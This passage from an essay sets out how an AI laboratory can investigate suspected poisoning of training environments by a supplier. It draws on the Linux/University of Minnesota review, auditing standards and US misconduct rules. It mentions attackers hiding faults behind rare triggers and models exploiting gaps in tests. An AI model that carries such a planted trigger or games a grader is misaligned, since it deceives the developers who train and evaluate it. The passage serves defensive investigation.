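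The opposing view is that removing one environment fixes only the fault the laboratory found. *Malice in Agentland* considers an attacker who poses as a data provider. Such an attacker may have hidden other faults better, for instance behind rare triggers. Evidence of intent would therefore give the laboratory reason to distrust everything from that supplier and any model trained on it.

In 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota used false identities to submit deliberately flawed code changes to the Linux operating system, to test whether reviewers would notice. Seven months later, in 2021, university developers sent several more poor changes. Many people assumed this was another trick, according to the Linux Foundation Technical Advisory Board's *Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident* (2021). Linux developers stopped accepting changes from the university and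 reviewed all its earlier ones. The board wanted to establish the intent behind any flawed changes, but also to remove them "regardless of intent".

The review covered 435 changes. Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal* reports that 349 were correct and 39 still needed fixing. A reader commenting under LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021) noted that the board thanked 85 developers for working on the review. Since nobody reviewed a similar sample from other contributors, the 39 faulty changes don't show that the university's work was unusually bad.

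After the report came out, the developer Pavel Machek objected that the university hadn't deceived anyone in 2021, and asked whether the Linux community owed it an apology. Cook (2021), a member of the board, replied that an earlier announcement should have distinguished intentional flaws from unintentional ones, and left the question of an apology to the developer who had imposed the ban. Even with proof of an earlier deception, people had been too quick to assume that poor work was malicious.

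For environments, each view seems right for a different decision. A developer can remove a faulty environment without judging intent. Deciding whether to review the supplier's other environments requires only an estimate of the probability of poisoning. If the review costs $C$, catches a poison with probability $s$ and would then prevent a loss of $L$, it is worthwhile when the probability of poisoning exceeds $C/(sL)$. With a cost of $50,000, a 50% chance of catching the poison and a possible loss of $10 million, the threshold is 1%, so the 2% base rate is enough to justify a review. Accusing the supplier requires much stronger evidence.

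### Standards of proof in auditing and research

Auditors make the same distinction between error and fraud. *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025), issued by the IAASB, the international body that sets auditing standards, separates the two by whether the underlying action was intentional. According to the standard, procedures that work well for finding errors may not work for fraud. Auditors may identify or suspect fraud, but they don't decide whether it occurred in the legal sense.

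An auditor who finds a misstatement due to fraud must reconsider whether management's statements and the evidence already collected are reliable, taking possible collusion into account. The standard also requires auditors to consider the effect on earlier audits where relevant. For a laboratory, this would mean rechecking the supplier's test results and any models already trained on that supplier's environments.

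The US rule on misconduct in federally funded health research sets a clearer standard of proof (Federal Register, 2024). A finding of misconduct requires a significant departure from accepted practice that was intentional, knowing or reckless. The institution must prove this by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning it is more likely than not, and must give due consideration to credible evidence of honest error. With starting odds of 1 to 50, meeting this standard of proof takes a likelihood ratio above 50.

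Recklessness is a useful category for suppliers. If a company keeps selling graders that it knows accept wrong answers, a laboratory has good reason to stop buying from it, even if nobody intended to poison a model.

The rule also treats some responses to an investigation as evidence of misconduct, including deliberately destroying relevant records after learning of the allegations and refusing to hand over records that the accused person claims to have. A supplier might refuse for commercial reasons, so a laboratory's contract should give it the right to see development records.

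According to the rule, interviews for a full investigation take an estimated 300 hours and the final report another 160. Doing both for all 408 real faults in the example would take about 188,000 hours. The rule therefore begins with a brief assessment, followed by an inquiry and then a full investigation only if the evidence warrants one, and a laboratory needs similar stages.

### From an alarm to a decision about a supplier

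The early steps resemble the response to a signal in a clinical trial, but suspicion of an attack makes it more important to preserve evidence and compare suppliers:

1. **Confirm the alarm and pause the environment.** The *Avalon-M1* developers checked every finding against the raw logs before acting. The laboratory should also save the rollouts, the grader and every version of the environment before contacting the supplier.
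2. **Find the fault.** *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one set of model judges that investigates whether tasks without successes are hard, unclear or broken, and another that checks whether successful answers exploited gaps in the tests. People should confirm important verdicts by running the code.
3. **Repair or remove the environment.** The laboratory should also check what the model learned from it, and return to an earlier checkpoint if necessary.
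4. **Search every supplier for the same flaw.** This shows how common the flaw is, which determines what it says about intent.
5. **Test the signs of intent.** Reviewers can remove the suspicious behaviour and grade again, vary the possible trigger, and trace who or what wrote the code.
6. **Review more of the supplier's environments.** A random sample from other suppliers, reviewed in the same way, provides the comparison that the Linux review lacked.
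7. **Ask the supplier for an explanation and records.** Questions should concern the code and its history, without revealing how the detector works. In its *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021), the University of Minnesota disclosed an account that the board had missed. A hostile supplier would be less helpful.
8. **Give the decision to someone who didn't run the investigation.** The possible findings should include honest error, recklessness, poisoning by the supplier, poisoning by an intruder or a single employee, and insufficient evidence. The supplier should see the main evidence and have a chance to reply first.

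A wrong accusation could put a small supplier out of business, since most environment startups have only one to three customers. The laboratory would lose a source of training tasks, and other suppliers might start hiding their mistakes. A rival could also plant a flaw to get a competitor dropped. Dropping suppliers after one confirmed fault would be unworkable, because 408 faults among 40 suppliers is an average of about ten each.

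The laboratory can limit this damage by keeping its suspicion confidential while it investigates. Under the US misconduct rule, an institution must restrict who learns the names of the people involved until it makes a final finding, but it can acknowledge before then that data may be unreliable. A laboratory could similarly warn other customers that a grader is faulty without alleging that anyone broke it on purpose.
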